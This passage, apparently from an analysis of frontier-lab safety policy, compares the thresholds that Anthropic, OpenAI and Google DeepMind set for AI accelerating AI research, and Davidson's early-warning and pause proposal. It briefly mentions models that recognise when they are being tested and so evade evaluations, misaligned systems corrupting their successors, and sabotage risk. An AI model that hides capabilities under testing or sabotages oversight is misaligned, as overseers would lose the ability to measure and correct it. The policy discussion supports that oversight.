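| Anthropic | AI can replace all its researchers and engineers, or plausibly doubles the pace of progress | Carry out ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish risk reports that outsiders have reviewed |
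| OpenAI, High | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good engineer | Protect its models with stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI does superhuman research, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Stop further development until it has defined adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthen security |
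| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Strengthen security further |
| Davidson's proposal | AI could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–2023 | Pause at an earlier warning sign unless strong protections are already in place |

Anthropic's threshold does not oblige it to pause. Its policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The industry-wide recommendations are much stricter. Under them, a developer should make a strong argument that even states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that its own staff, including the chief executive, could not misuse them. Anthropic says it can't commit to these standards on its own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that, on balance, it is better for a company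 to admit such constraints than to retain promises it won't honour.

OpenAI's limits are less settled. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 version did not yet specify the company's responses to Critical capabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has also written that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The principle is clear, but it can't work as a trigger without a test for "safely".

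### Davidson's early warnings

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) treats the ability to triple the pace of AI progress as one of the most dangerous capabilities an AI system can have. A lab that used to halve the computing power it needed for a given result every year would now halve it every four months, and so need one-eighth as much after a year. He thinks this would probably require AI to do more than 75% of AI research tasks, and that progress might soon become much faster still.

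He therefore proposes that labs act before that point, as soon as either of two warning signs appears. One is that a lab makes three years of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The other is that AI can do many research tasks on its own, which a test of ten such tasks might show. To be useful, the test must be easy enough that any AI system able to triple the pace of progress would pass it.

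A lab that sees either sign should pause unless it already has security that would stop a well-resourced state, controls that prevent a misaligned system from corrupting its successors, and an outside organisation that approves major decisions. Davidson also suggests limiting how fast the lab advances and having its internal AI workers use more than twice as much computing power on alignment as on capabilities. A lab could set these last two measures aside if it would otherwise fall behind a less cautious competitor. Davidson is least confident in the alignment rule, because alignment and capabilities work are hard to separate.

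METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled does not show that the company has reached Davidson's warning sign. METR measured overall capabilities against a period that ended in October 2025, while Davidson's sign concerns software alone and uses 2020 to 2023 as its baseline. To use the sign, a lab would have to reconstruct its progress in those years.

### False alarms and late warnings

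Davidson asks for three years' worth of progress so that a short lucky period doesn't set off the alarm. If the lab is nearly certain that AI is responsible, he would accept one year's worth of progress in six months, which gives an earlier warning. The table shows when each test would set off the alarm, compared with when the lab's software progress reaches the danger level of three times its normal pace. It assumes that progress starts at the normal pace and that the pace then doubles at regular intervals.

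| The pace doubles every | Three years of progress in 18 months | One year of progress in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 5 months before | 11 months before |
| 12 months | 1 month after | 4 months before |
| 6 months | 4 months after | 3 weeks before |

Davidson warns that measuring past progress won't help if acceleration is sudden, but the 18-month test fails even when the pace takes a year to double. The test averages the pace over 18 months, including the slower early months, so when the average reaches twice the normal pace, the current pace is already 3.2 times normal. Davidson wants labs to take measurements every two months, which could delay either alarm by up to two more months.

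Testing a model directly gives a faster answer, which is why Davidson adds the ten research tasks. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds would work similarly across the industry. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces them to Pachocki's 22 November essay, which called for shared measures of progress and of people's ability to monitor AI. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so tests could miss a dangerous capability.

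Companies can also be slow to recognise acceleration in their own research. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted, in an updated filing for its share sale, that it had not always identified significant acceleration immediately and might miss it again. Anthropic also said it might soon reach its self-improvement threshold but had not found that any current model exceeded it. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July, nearly four months earlier, had plausibly crossed the threshold. Outsiders who see only released models may learn even later. Thezvi notes that people could still argue from Anthropic's public models alone that progress had not sped up, until METR included the unreleased ones.

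A lab that wants to avoid late warnings has to accept some false alarms. Suppose its estimate of its pace is as uncertain as METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic, and its threshold is 2. If it waits to pause until the whole range is above 2, the true pace may already be dangerous. If it pauses whenever the top of the range passes 2, it will often pause unnecessarily. If the lab has a three-month lead, one false alarm that stops development for three months leaves it with no lead when a real emergency comes.

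The lab can reduce this problem by choosing a first response that does little harm if it proves unnecessary. OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and it moved work on the model to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. If the early suspicion had been wrong, the company would have lost a few weeks of convenient access to one model.

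Anthropic did something similar in February, when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model had not crossed an earlier threshold for automating research. It found this increasingly hard to establish and more subjective than it would have liked. Davidson's proposal for disputed alarms is stricter. The lab would pause, let a few employees use the model in a controlled experiment and measure how much faster they worked. If it then decided to continue, it would review that decision every month for six months and set a new test that would trigger another pause.

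A lab can avoid some timing problems by checking models between stages of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI controls when a model moves on, so the review can't come too late for that step. The review can still miss a danger. It also examines only one model at a time, so a lab needs to watch the pace of its research as a whole too.

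### Measures that need an earlier start

A lab shouldn't wait for a trigger, even a reliable one, before starting a measure that takes longer than the warning lasts. If a security programme takes 24 months and the trigger gives four months' warning, the lab has to do the first 20 months of work before the trigger, when nothing seems urgent. It should plan that work around a date from the early end of the forecasts. If it wants to be 90% sure of finishing in time and sees a 10% chance of automated research by March 2028, it should have started the programme in March 2026. If it hasn't, it can still start now and rely on faster substitutes, such as isolating its best systems, until the programme is complete.

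Many precautions are slow to build but quick to use, so a lab can combine a fixed date with a trigger. For example, it can build secure research environments by the date and move its staff into them only when the trigger is met. Anthropic's policy is compatible with this, since it suggests that earlier thresholds, which would be easier to measure and bring lighter duties, might be sensible.

Joint delays at the end need the same preparation. The lab and its rival have to agree beforehand on what counts as the end, who checks it, and what each will stop doing. If they start negotiating only when the warning comes, automated research may arrive before they agree.
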